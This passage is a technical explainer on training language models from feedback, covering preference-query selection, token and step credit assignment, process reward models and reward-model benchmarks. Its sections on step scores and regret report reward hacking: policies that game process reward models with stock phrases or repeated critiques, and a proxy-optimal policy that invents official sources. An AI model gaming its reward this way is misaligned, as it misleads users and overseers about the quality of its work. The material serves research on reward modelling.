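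These designs waste judgements on pairs whose winner is already clear. In the table, the whole range 2 ± 1.5 is positive, so another answer would make the estimate more precise without changing which response wins. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes subtracting the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and asking about the pair with the largest result. That gives −0.5 for the pair with a clear winner and 0.5 for the two different answers.

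They show how large the difference can be with an example of 100 unrelated pairs, where the score gap is 0.1 for one pair and 1 for the rest. A G-optimal rule asks about every pair equally often, so it needs on the order of 10,000 judgements to identify every winner. Their rule needs on the order of 200. It also did better than standard methods on real preference datasets.

However, Zhao and Jun count success as naming the winner of every pair, which is not quite what training requires. About half of those 200 judgements go to the one pair whose responses differ by only 0.1, where a mistake would hardly affect the policy. Training also depends on how large the differences are, so a more precise estimate can still be useful when the winner is clear. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

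Comparing the best response with the worst gives the most reliable answers, since even a careless judge can usually tell them apart. But if the reward model is right that their scores differ by 5, the judge's choice carries only about 0.06 bits of information. This comparison is more useful when the reward model may be badly wrong. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in the reward model will produce responses that score very highly without being good, and a few judges preferring the supposedly worst response would expose this. Asghari and colleagues instead train the policy on the reward model's scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring samples, which requires no judgements, and use the judge only for pairs that are in doubt.

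Choosing comparisons on which many reward models disagree avoids both ties and clear winners. But the 100 networks in the information-directed algorithm all take the same internal representation of the text as input. If that representation doesn't encode that a quotation is invented, the networks have no basis for making different predictions about it, and the algorithm is unlikely to request human judgments on it.

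## Working out which part of a long output earned the reward

Even a well-chosen comparison produces only one judgment of a whole response, and training must use it to adjust the probability of every token. Credit assignment can divide that judgment among tokens, steps such as one line of a proof, or turns. A turn is one complete message or tool call from the model, plus whatever the user or computer returns.

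*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes the token-level version of this problem, in which each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the only reward comes after the last token. Standard chatbot training avoids the problem by treating the whole response as one action, but this gives every token the same credit.

A single reward for the whole output becomes a cruder signal as outputs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on credit assignment, puts responses in early chat training at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. In one setup, agents fixing bugs in real software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of one wrong command at turn 3, dozens of sensible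 commands after it get the same penalty.

### The same credit for every token

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same task and compares them. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the $G$ attempts in its group:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

Suppose each attempt at a task earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, for example from an answer check. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average, is then +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. Many versions also divide by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

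Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If one of the two successful attempts included a wrong tool call that the model later corrected, training reinforces the wrong call as strongly as the correction. Training also makes the good work in the six failed attempts less likely.

The method still works because these errors cancel out over many attempts. Suppose the wrong call appears in half of all attempts, and 15% of attempts with it succeed, compared with 35% of those without it. The overall success rate is then 25%, so attempts with the call have an average advantage of 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, and on balance training makes the call rarer. A habit that makes no difference to the result, such as opening with a greeting, has an average advantage of zero.

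This is difficult because it can take many attempts. Individual advantages are either +0.75 or −0.25, so an average of −0.10 stands out from the noise (at twice its standard error) only after about 50 attempts that contain the call. If the call made success only two percentage points less likely, 24% against 26%, it would take about 7,300 attempts. Those would total under four million tokens at 500 tokens per attempt, but nearly a billion at 131,000.

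Long tasks take more compute to learn from, both because each attempt takes more compute and because the result depends on more decisions, many of which have only a small effect. Zhang points out that there is no fixed rule for how fast the required compute grows, since it also depends on how the decisions affect one another. Training can assess many decisions without a separate experiment for each, because the same mistake turns up in many tasks and attempts that share an opening already provide a comparison. If four of the eight attempts begin with the same tool call and all four fail, that call gets −0.25 every time. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) cites a proof that GRPO contains a hidden step-level reward of this kind.

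### Predicting the result partway through

A second network, called a *value function* or critic, can predict from the text so far how likely an attempt is to succeed. A step then earns credit according to how much it changes the prediction. With invented predictions, the successful attempt that began with a wrong tool call looks like this:

| Step | Predicted chance of success, before → after | Change | Final result minus the chance before |
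|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool call | 0.25 → 0.05 | **−0.20** | +0.75 |
| Repair | 0.05 → 0.30 | **+0.25** | +0.95 |
| Rest of the work | 0.30 → 1 | **+0.70** | +0.70 |

The changes in the critic's prediction penalise the wrong call even though the attempt succeeded. They add up to 0.75, the advantage of the whole attempt, because using them as rewards is potential-based shaping, with the critic's prediction as the potential of each partial text.

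The last column uses the real result instead of the next prediction. It relies less on the critic but is noisier, and it rewards the wrong call. Developers usually mix the two. If $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$, *generalised advantage estimation* gives the step

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the change alone, and $\lambda=1$ gives the last column. With $\lambda=0.5$, the wrong call gets −0.20 + 0.125 + 0.175 = +0.10.

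This depends on the critic detecting that the call was wrong. If its prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.40 at that point, the increase rewards the mistake. A critic for a language model has to process thousands of tokens and produce a reliable prediction at each point, and *GraphHCA* (2026) describes such critics as resource-intensive and sometimes unstable. GRPO became popular partly because it doesn't need a critic. Some developers make prediction easier by giving the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer, which is possible because the critic is used only in training.

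### Running the rest again

Developers can also estimate the chance of success from an intermediate point by having the policy finish the attempt from there several times and counting how often it succeeds. *VinePPO*, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaced the critic's predictions with these estimates. According to Zhang, it beat training with a critic on two sets of mathematics problems.

The counts don't depend on a second network's estimates, but they take a lot of computation. Generating eight continuations from every token of a 23,000-token answer would mean 184,000 continuations. Measuring only at the boundaries between 50 steps would still take about 400 per answer.

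These estimates are also noisy. If a step lowers the true chance of success from 0.25 to 0.05, the estimated change of −0.20 has a standard error of 0.17 with eight continuations on each side of the step, and 0.09 with 32. *ProbePO* (2026), which re-runs answers from only a few chosen points, divided one answer to a mathematics problem into three segments. With eight continuations, the segments received credits of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72. With 32, they received +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53, so the middle segment still counted against the answer, but only about a quarter as much.

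One way to deal with the noise is to give step credit less weight when it is less reliable. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the credit for the whole attempt and adjusts it for each step by comparing what happened after different actions in the same situation. It multiplies the adjustment by a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from the choice of action. If a fifth of the variation comes from the action and the rest from later chance events, the adjustment shrinks to about a fifth of its size. The method needs no extra attempts and no critic, and it improved results on three sets of simulated tasks for agents.

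Re-running from partway through is hardest for agents that interact with the outside world. Developers can easily give a language model the first half of a proof again and have it write the rest. To re-run a coding agent from turn 30, they need a copy of its files and running programs as they were at that moment, and restoring that copy can take seconds or minutes. If the agent used a website that has since changed, or sent an email that a customer has already read, developers can't restore the earlier conditions.

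### What a log can leave undecided

Zhang explains why the exact copy matters. Saying that an action deserves credit means that the result would have been worse with some other action, so the claim has to specify the alternative and what happens afterwards. Let $z$ be the complete situation just before the action $a$. Let $q$ be the rule for choosing an alternative action $a'$, and let $\rho$ stand for everything that follows, including the policy that finishes the task and the way of scoring the result. The credit for $a$ is

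$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)-R(a')\;\big|\;z,\;a'\sim q,\;\rho\big]$$

where $R(a)$ is the final reward after taking $a$. If developers restore $z$ exactly, run both actions from it and treat both runs the same way afterwards, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. They have then measured a causal effect, as in a randomised trial.

The result depends on the choice of $q$. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time after a certain web search, 50% after the action it would usually take instead, and 20% if it does nothing. The search earns +0.10 compared with the usual action and +0.40 compared with doing nothing, and both values are correct.

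Without restoring the state, developers have only the log of what happened, and Zhang proves that a log may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden coin toss decides the action, the recorded text before the action is always the same, and every attempt succeeds. To make this concrete, imagine an agent that looks at a screenshot to see whether a server has frozen, and restarts the server only if it has. The log records text but no screenshots. The server freezes half the time, and two different worlds would produce the same log:

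| What the screenshot showed | What the agent did | If it had done the opposite in world 1 | If it had done the opposite in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server frozen | Restarted it and succeeded | Failure | Success |
| Server working | Left it alone and succeeded | Success | Failure |
| **Average effect of restarting** | | **+½** | **−½** |

In world 1, restarting fixes a frozen server and doesn't harm a working one. In world 2, a frozen server recovers by itself, and restarting a working one ruins the job. The log shows only that half the attempts included a restart and all of them succeeded. A million more attempts would look the same, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether restarting deserves credit or blame.

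This affects methods that assign credit in hindsight. One of them, which *GraphHCA* builds on, compares how often an action appears in successful attempts with how often it appears overall. In the earlier example, the wrong tool call appears in 50% of all attempts but only 30% of successful ones, so the method correctly finds that success is 0.6 times as likely after the call as on average. For the server, both figures are 50%, which suggests that restarting makes no difference, and this is wrong in both worlds. Other methods use a language model to read the finished log and judge which turns mattered. The model's general knowledge of servers may be enough to produce the correct judgment, but then the credit comes from that knowledge and not from the log.

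The proof applies only when the log leaves out something that influenced the choice, so it is less damaging to ordinary training than it may sound. A language model picks its tokens partly at random. If developers record everything it received as input, its choices therefore work like random assignment in an experiment, and comparing many attempts gives an unbiased estimate of their effects. The estimate still covers only actions that the policy sometimes takes. For example, if an agent always restarts a frozen server, its attempts provide no evidence about what would happen if it didn't.

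### Dividing a response's score among its tokens

The reward model itself offers a cheaper source of credit. It scores complete responses, but it can also score the beginning of one. In *RED* (2025), Jiahui Li and colleagues give each token the change in the score when that token joins the text:

$$r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$ and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including it. The changes in score from each token add up to the score of the whole response, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. But people compared complete responses, so the reward model has learned little about scoring partial ones. For example, the score may drop sharply at "You should never" and recover only when the rest of the sentence gives good advice.

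Other methods divide the reward differently. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) first splits it among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence, with shares that always add up to the total. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes P2T, which gives every token in a step the reward for that step and then adds more for tokens with more influence on the score. Neither method guarantees correct shares, because comparisons of whole responses fit many divisions equally well, as potential-based shaping showed. The shares therefore reflect how the reward model happens to work internally.

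Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, look at what training is about to do to each token. Their method, DATC, estimates how much the score would change if the policy became more likely to choose that token again:

1. It calculates the *gradient* of the score at each position, which approximates how the score would change if a different token stood there.
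2. It combines the gradient with the policy's current probabilities for all possible tokens. The result, $d_t$, is positive if making the chosen token more likely should raise the score.
3. It multiplies $d_t$ by the advantage $A$ of the response and converts the products into weights with an average of 1.

With $T$ tokens in the response and a number $\tau$ that controls how uneven the weights are, each token's advantage becomes

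$$A_t=A\,w_t,\qquad w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

The policy's probabilities matter because some tokens involve no real choice. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the chosen one raises the standardised score by 1 point compared with the other. If the policy gave each a 50% chance, $d_t$ is 0.25. If it gave the chosen one a 99% chance, $d_t$ is about 0.0002, since training can hardly make that token more likely.

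In one poor response, the model guessed from inconclusive clues that a search engine was Google. DATC gave the word "Google" a high weight, so training suppressed it more than the surrounding words.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on a 14-billion-parameter model, using two benchmarks on which another language model compares each response with a reference:

| How training divides the credit | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
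|---|---|---|
| Equally (GRPO) | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| By change in the score (RED) | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| By influence on the score (P2T) | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| By expected effect of the update (DATC) | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC's weights in random order | 32.6% | 27.0% |

The last row shows that uneven credit does harm if it falls on the wrong tokens. DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to the computing time, far less than re-running would, but its gain varied a lot. When the same model started from a version that already followed instructions well, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, which is within the variation between runs. RED's poor result comes from a test by the developers of a rival method. However, Zhang's survey reports that RED improved on equal credit in its own experiments.

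DATC cannot reverse a token's credit because its weights are always positive. In these experiments they stayed between ¼ and 4, so the wrong tool call in a successful attempt would get an advantage between +0.19 and +3, and training would still make it more likely. The method also depends entirely on the reward model. In one good response, DATC gave a very high weight to "accurately" in the phrase "or more accurately, Ancient Greece". The weight may reward a useful correction, or just a word that makes any sentence sound more careful.

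### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a response. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the approach well known in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as good, bad or neutral, and trained a reward model on the labels. This model picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. They used it to choose among finished solutions and did not train a policy to raise its scores.

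Marking steps by hand is slow and requires people who can follow the mathematics. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, marks steps automatically by sampling continuations from each step and counting the step as good if enough of them reach the right answer. However, this measures whether the policy can still succeed, which is different from whether the step is correct, because a strong policy may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct one. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that process reward models trained on such marks generalise worse than those trained on marks from people or a language-model judge.

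It is also unclear how to combine the step scores. Adding them up rewards padding, because ten trivial steps that score 0.9 each total 9, while a correct four-step solution whose steps score 0.95 each totals only 3.8. A 2025 method called PURE uses the lowest step score instead, so a single bad step gives the whole solution a low score and extra steps cannot raise it.

Steps are harder to grade outside mathematics. Whether a web search was a good idea depends on what it finds, and an agent may be right to check something that turns out not to matter. A judge who sees the outcome may penalize a decision that was reasonable given the information available at the time.

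### When the step score becomes the target

Leike and colleagues saw an advantage in reward modelling because it moves credit assignment from the user to the agent. The user judges only outcomes, and the agent works out which actions led to them, so it can discover methods the user would not have thought of. Users who know something about good methods can shape the reward to hint at them.

Step scores leave part of the work to whoever marks the steps, who has to decide what good progress looks like. Training then favors steps that look like that. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only the scores from a process reward model as the reward. They tried two such reward models.

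With the first, from the company Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never got above 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score on these problems had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rewording reduced it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it didn't come from correct reasoning either, since the policy still got almost every problem wrong.

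The second reward model, from the developers of Qwen, identifies the first wrong step in a solution, so Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy was writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned a perfect score with no correct answers. Taking the lowest score prevents padding, but it doesn't penalize a response with no mathematics, because that response contains no wrong step.

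This was a severe test because the policy was too weak to produce more than a handful of correct solutions for training to reinforce, and no reward depended on the final answer. Step scores can also fail when the outcome is rewarded too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques of responses and earned a process reward when its critiques matched those written by people. Late in training, it began to repeat identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, and the developers had to tell the judge to check for repetition.

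Zhao and colleagues offer the most useful evidence on whether step scores are worth the risk, because they compared training with and without them on short and long tasks. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. It chose shots, put them in order, cut them to length or, in the longest task (Fine Cut), added sound and transitions. One language model judged every turn. The outcome reward came from a different model, a comparison with the real trailer or both. For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, the advantage was

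$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\lambda P_{i,t}$$

where $A_i$ is the usual advantage for the whole attempt and $P_{i,t}$ measures how good the turn looked compared with the same-numbered turn in other attempts. (This $\lambda$ is the weight of the step score and has nothing to do with the one for critics.) In one version, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 rounds of training. In another, it fell to zero between rounds 20 and 30.

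| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Attempts cut off before finishing | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 42 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 45 |
| With step scores throughout | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 82 |
| With step scores at first | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 57 |

When step scores were used throughout training, the model learned to inspect more footage and correct itself more often, as a good editor would. It then overdid this, and in nearly half of its attempts it was still gathering evidence when its budget ran out. Its step scores kept rising while its outcome reward fell. Removing the step scores partway through training preserved most of the good habits, and the outcome reward then corrected the excess.

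The benefit was almost entirely on Fine Cut. On the three shorter tasks, the version with temporary step scores averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the untrained model's attempts at Fine Cut mixed good and bad turns much more than its attempts at the other tasks did, so giving every turn the same credit was less accurate.

Even finer feedback, given on every token, did not help. In another version, the model learned to imitate the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model, which was given extra information. When that information was the reference answer, the average score was 0.277, slightly worse than with no training. When it was advice on each turn, the score fell to 0.044, and the trained model almost stopped writing out its reasoning.

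Leike and colleagues' division of labour therefore holds up best when the user's judgement of the outcome remains the final target and step scores guide training temporarily. For tasks of ordinary length, rewarding the outcome alone often works as well. The evidence for long tasks is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested one final model for each version, and Zhang found that half of the 42 papers he checked in detail reported no measure of uncertainty.

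An outcome reward also leaves the problem unsolved when the outcome itself is hard to judge. Fine Cut has no answer key, so the same language model supplied the outcome reward during training and scored the finished trailers. The improvement from 0.201 to 0.293 shows that the policy got better at earning high scores from that judge on films it had not seen. It is evidence that an audience would prefer the new trailers only to the extent that the judge's scores can be trusted.

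## Testing a reward model before training on it

Training on a reward model costs far more than testing it, so developers first try to find out whether its scores are reliable. They usually measure its accuracy by holding some comparisons back from its training data and counting how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred.

### How developers build a benchmark

*RewardBench* (2024) turned this test into a public benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased requests that people typed to chatbots. In most domains the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

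| Domain | Prompts | How the developers know which response is right | Score of the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses contain errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u | 160 | A program checks each response | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria for when to refuse, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
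| Focus | 495 | The three bad responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties, such as naming a colour of the rainbow | 102 | People checked the lists of right and wrong answers | 81.2 |

In the last domain, a good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly prefer red to green.

The eight-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2025, trained on 26 million checked comparisons, has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1. Newer chatbots acting as judges score higher on an easier version of the benchmark. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the same prompts into pairs and left out the ties, and GPT-5 got 93.4% of the pairs right. If its mistakes on different pairs were independent, it would pick the best of four about 81% of the time, so its score may be closer to Skywork's than it looks.

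### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores.

The results differed when the same team used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because their developers had built them from a different model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model.

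Other studies have also found a weak or negative link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with a worse policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

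A reward model can also pick the right response for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy in separate runs with two reward models, or judges, that write out their reasoning and have benchmark accuracies of 87.9% and 88.5%. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's quality kept improving with the first judge and collapsed with the second. When the second judge picked the right response, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 37% of the time, against 20% for the first. For example, when someone says that their presentation went terribly, a judge might correctly pick the sympathetic reply, but do so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement can learn to add bullet points.

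When Lai and colleagues counted only correct choices with sound reasons, the correlation with the policy's quality rose from 0.38 to 0.92. That figure comes from only a handful of judges, and the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and graded how well the judges' reasons matched them. The method also needs a judge that gives reasons, which an ordinary reward model does not.

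Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, though some do no harm. Suppose that the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and that the policy initially writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one. If we train on these true values, the policy first learns to write mostly the mediocre response and can then stall there for a very long time. If we train on a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy learns to write the best one without stalling.

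Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they asked a model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one was much easier for the model, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. In other cases, half credit worked better. They also tried an accuracy measure that ignores a mistake when the overrated response scores below the policy's average, since training will make that response rarer anyway. This measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but still weakly.

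In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) questions whether a general benchmark makes sense, because each organisation has its own rules about matters such as what to refuse. He also found that a small translation metric from 2022 picked the better of two hard translations into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though it did much worse on translations into English.

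### Why the spread of the scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for that prompt:

$$\text{Var}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

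Only responses that the policy is likely to write contribute much. Let $V$ be the average of this variance over the training prompts when training starts. Razin and colleagues proved that the time $t$ that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t\ \ge\ k\,V^{-1/3}$$

where $k$ depends on the amount, the KL penalty and the network. This holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, none has much of an advantage, so each training step hardly changes the policy. The harder part of the proof shows that the steps cannot quickly grow larger later.

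Take two reward models that rank four responses identically, and a policy that starts by writing each response a quarter of the time:

| | Wide scores | Narrow scores |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Response B | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Response C | −0.3 | −0.003 |
| Response D | −0.9 | −0.009 |
| Reward variance | 0.45 | 0.000045 |
| Best of the four | A | A |
| Relative training time without a KL penalty | 1 | 100 |
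| How often the best policy writes A, with $\beta=0.1$ | 99.8% | 27% |

The two sets of scores are interchangeable for best-of-N, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N performance so well. In training, however, the narrow scores make every step a hundredth as large, and the KL penalty outweighs the small rewards.

Multiplying the narrow scores by 100 would fix this example, but no single multiplier works if a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The spread of scores also depends on which responses the policy writes. If a reward model gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else, a policy can learn almost nothing from it unless it sometimes writes the excellent response.

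Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold reward, varying how many of the compared responses came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the responses to any prompt. They then put all six on the same overall scale. The sixth model was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

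| Measured before training | Correlation with the rise in the reward used for training | Correlation with the rise in the gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

These correlations come from six reward models, one of them designed to demonstrate the effect, and they describe an early stage of training. With a smaller policy, the correlation between variance and the gold reward was only 0.41. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate reward models and could start to fall. The more accurate models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Variance therefore mainly indicates how fast the policy will change, and accuracy is still needed to judge whether the change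 will be an improvement.

### Whether normalising within a group removes the effect

Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the four responses in the example form a group, their advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 with either reward model, so the difference in speed disappears.

Real scores also contain noise, and the division enlarges it. Suppose irrelevant details of wording shift each score by about 0.01. This changes nothing with the wide scores, but A and B differ by only 0.006 in the narrow ones, so the wording often decides which comes first. The division then gives that accidental ordering as much weight in the update as a real difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of a normalised update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly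 Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when training with a Bradley–Terry-style reward.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case from a recommendation system whose reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If only one attempt in a group matches an item, that attempt gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward broke down, but another that also controlled the length of the lists went normally.

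Dividing can even change what the policy learns. *GradAlign* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so training favours responses that win often over those that win by a lot.

For pass-or-fail rewards, normalising only weakens the effect. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation with normalising, and to its square without it. With normalising, a task that the policy passes 1% of the time produces an update about a fifth as large as one it passes half the time, instead of a twenty-fifth. Razin and colleagues did not try GRPO with their shrunken scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether normalising would have helped. The other evidence suggests that normalising corrects a badly chosen scale but can't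 help a reward model that can't tell the policy's responses apart.

### Whose responses to test on

Benchmarks mostly contain responses from other models, while training uses the reward model only on responses from the policy. The experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how much this can matter:

| Responses the reward model learned from | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
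|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| None from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A benchmark of other models' responses would rank the last reward model highest and the first one lowest. Training on reward models of the last kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. They had probably learned to tell a strong model's answers from a weak model's, which helps little when both answers come from the same weak model.

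The responses used to train a reward model also affect the spread of its rewards. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when comparisons are built by picking the best of several samples, the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of samples that fall between them in quality. A reward model trained on the policy's own responses can therefore learn larger gaps between the responses the policy is likely to produce.

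### Why a small average error can still be costly

Even a test on the policy's own responses measures the average error, and training looks for the exceptions. Here *regret* means the difference in gold reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. In the following example the error is tiny and the regret is large:

| Response | Share of the starting policy's output | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
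|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor answer | 49.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Poor answer with an invented official source | 0.01% | 0 | 10 |

The reward model's average error is 0.001 points. It picks the better response in 99.98% of random pairs where one response is better, and its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the gold reward. But the policy with the highest proxy reward always invents a source, so its gold reward is 0, compared with 0.5 for the starting policy and a maximum of 1.

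A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With $\beta=2$, the best policy invents a source 1% of the time, and its gold reward rises to 0.62. With $\beta=1$, the best policy invents one 54% of the time, and its gold reward falls to 0.33. The $\beta=1$ policy has a KL divergence of only 4.4 nats from the starting policy, well below the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful stories.

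Shang and colleagues proved that if training is short enough, wrong scores for improbable responses make almost no difference, because training changes each response in proportion to how often it appears. In the example, the policy network's score for the good answer initially rises about 260 times as fast as its score for the invented source. But the threshold below which a response is improbable enough for this result to hold shrinks exponentially as training continues.

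Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same pattern in five settings, including a chatbot and a traffic simulator. In each, the proxy correlated with the gold reward under ordinary behaviour, but unrestricted training on the proxy lowered the gold reward. In the simulator, where the proxy was average speed, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely.

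### What restores a guarantee

The simplest sufficient condition for low regret limits the reward model's worst error instead of its average error. If every response's proxy reward is within $\varepsilon$ of its gold reward, the policy with the highest proxy reward has regret of at most $2\varepsilon$, because the reward model can overrate the chosen policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that real proxies often break this condition badly in unusual situations.

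Their own guarantee limits how far the policy moves. Let $c$ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the starting policy's responses, let $\sigma$ be each reward's standard deviation there, and let $\Delta$ be the average gain from training. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}-1\right]$$

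The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, whereas KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. In the example with $\beta=2$, $\chi^2$ is 1.3 and the formula guarantees a gain in gold reward of at least 0.11 (the actual gain is 0.12). With $\beta=1$, $\chi^2$ is about 2,900 and the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

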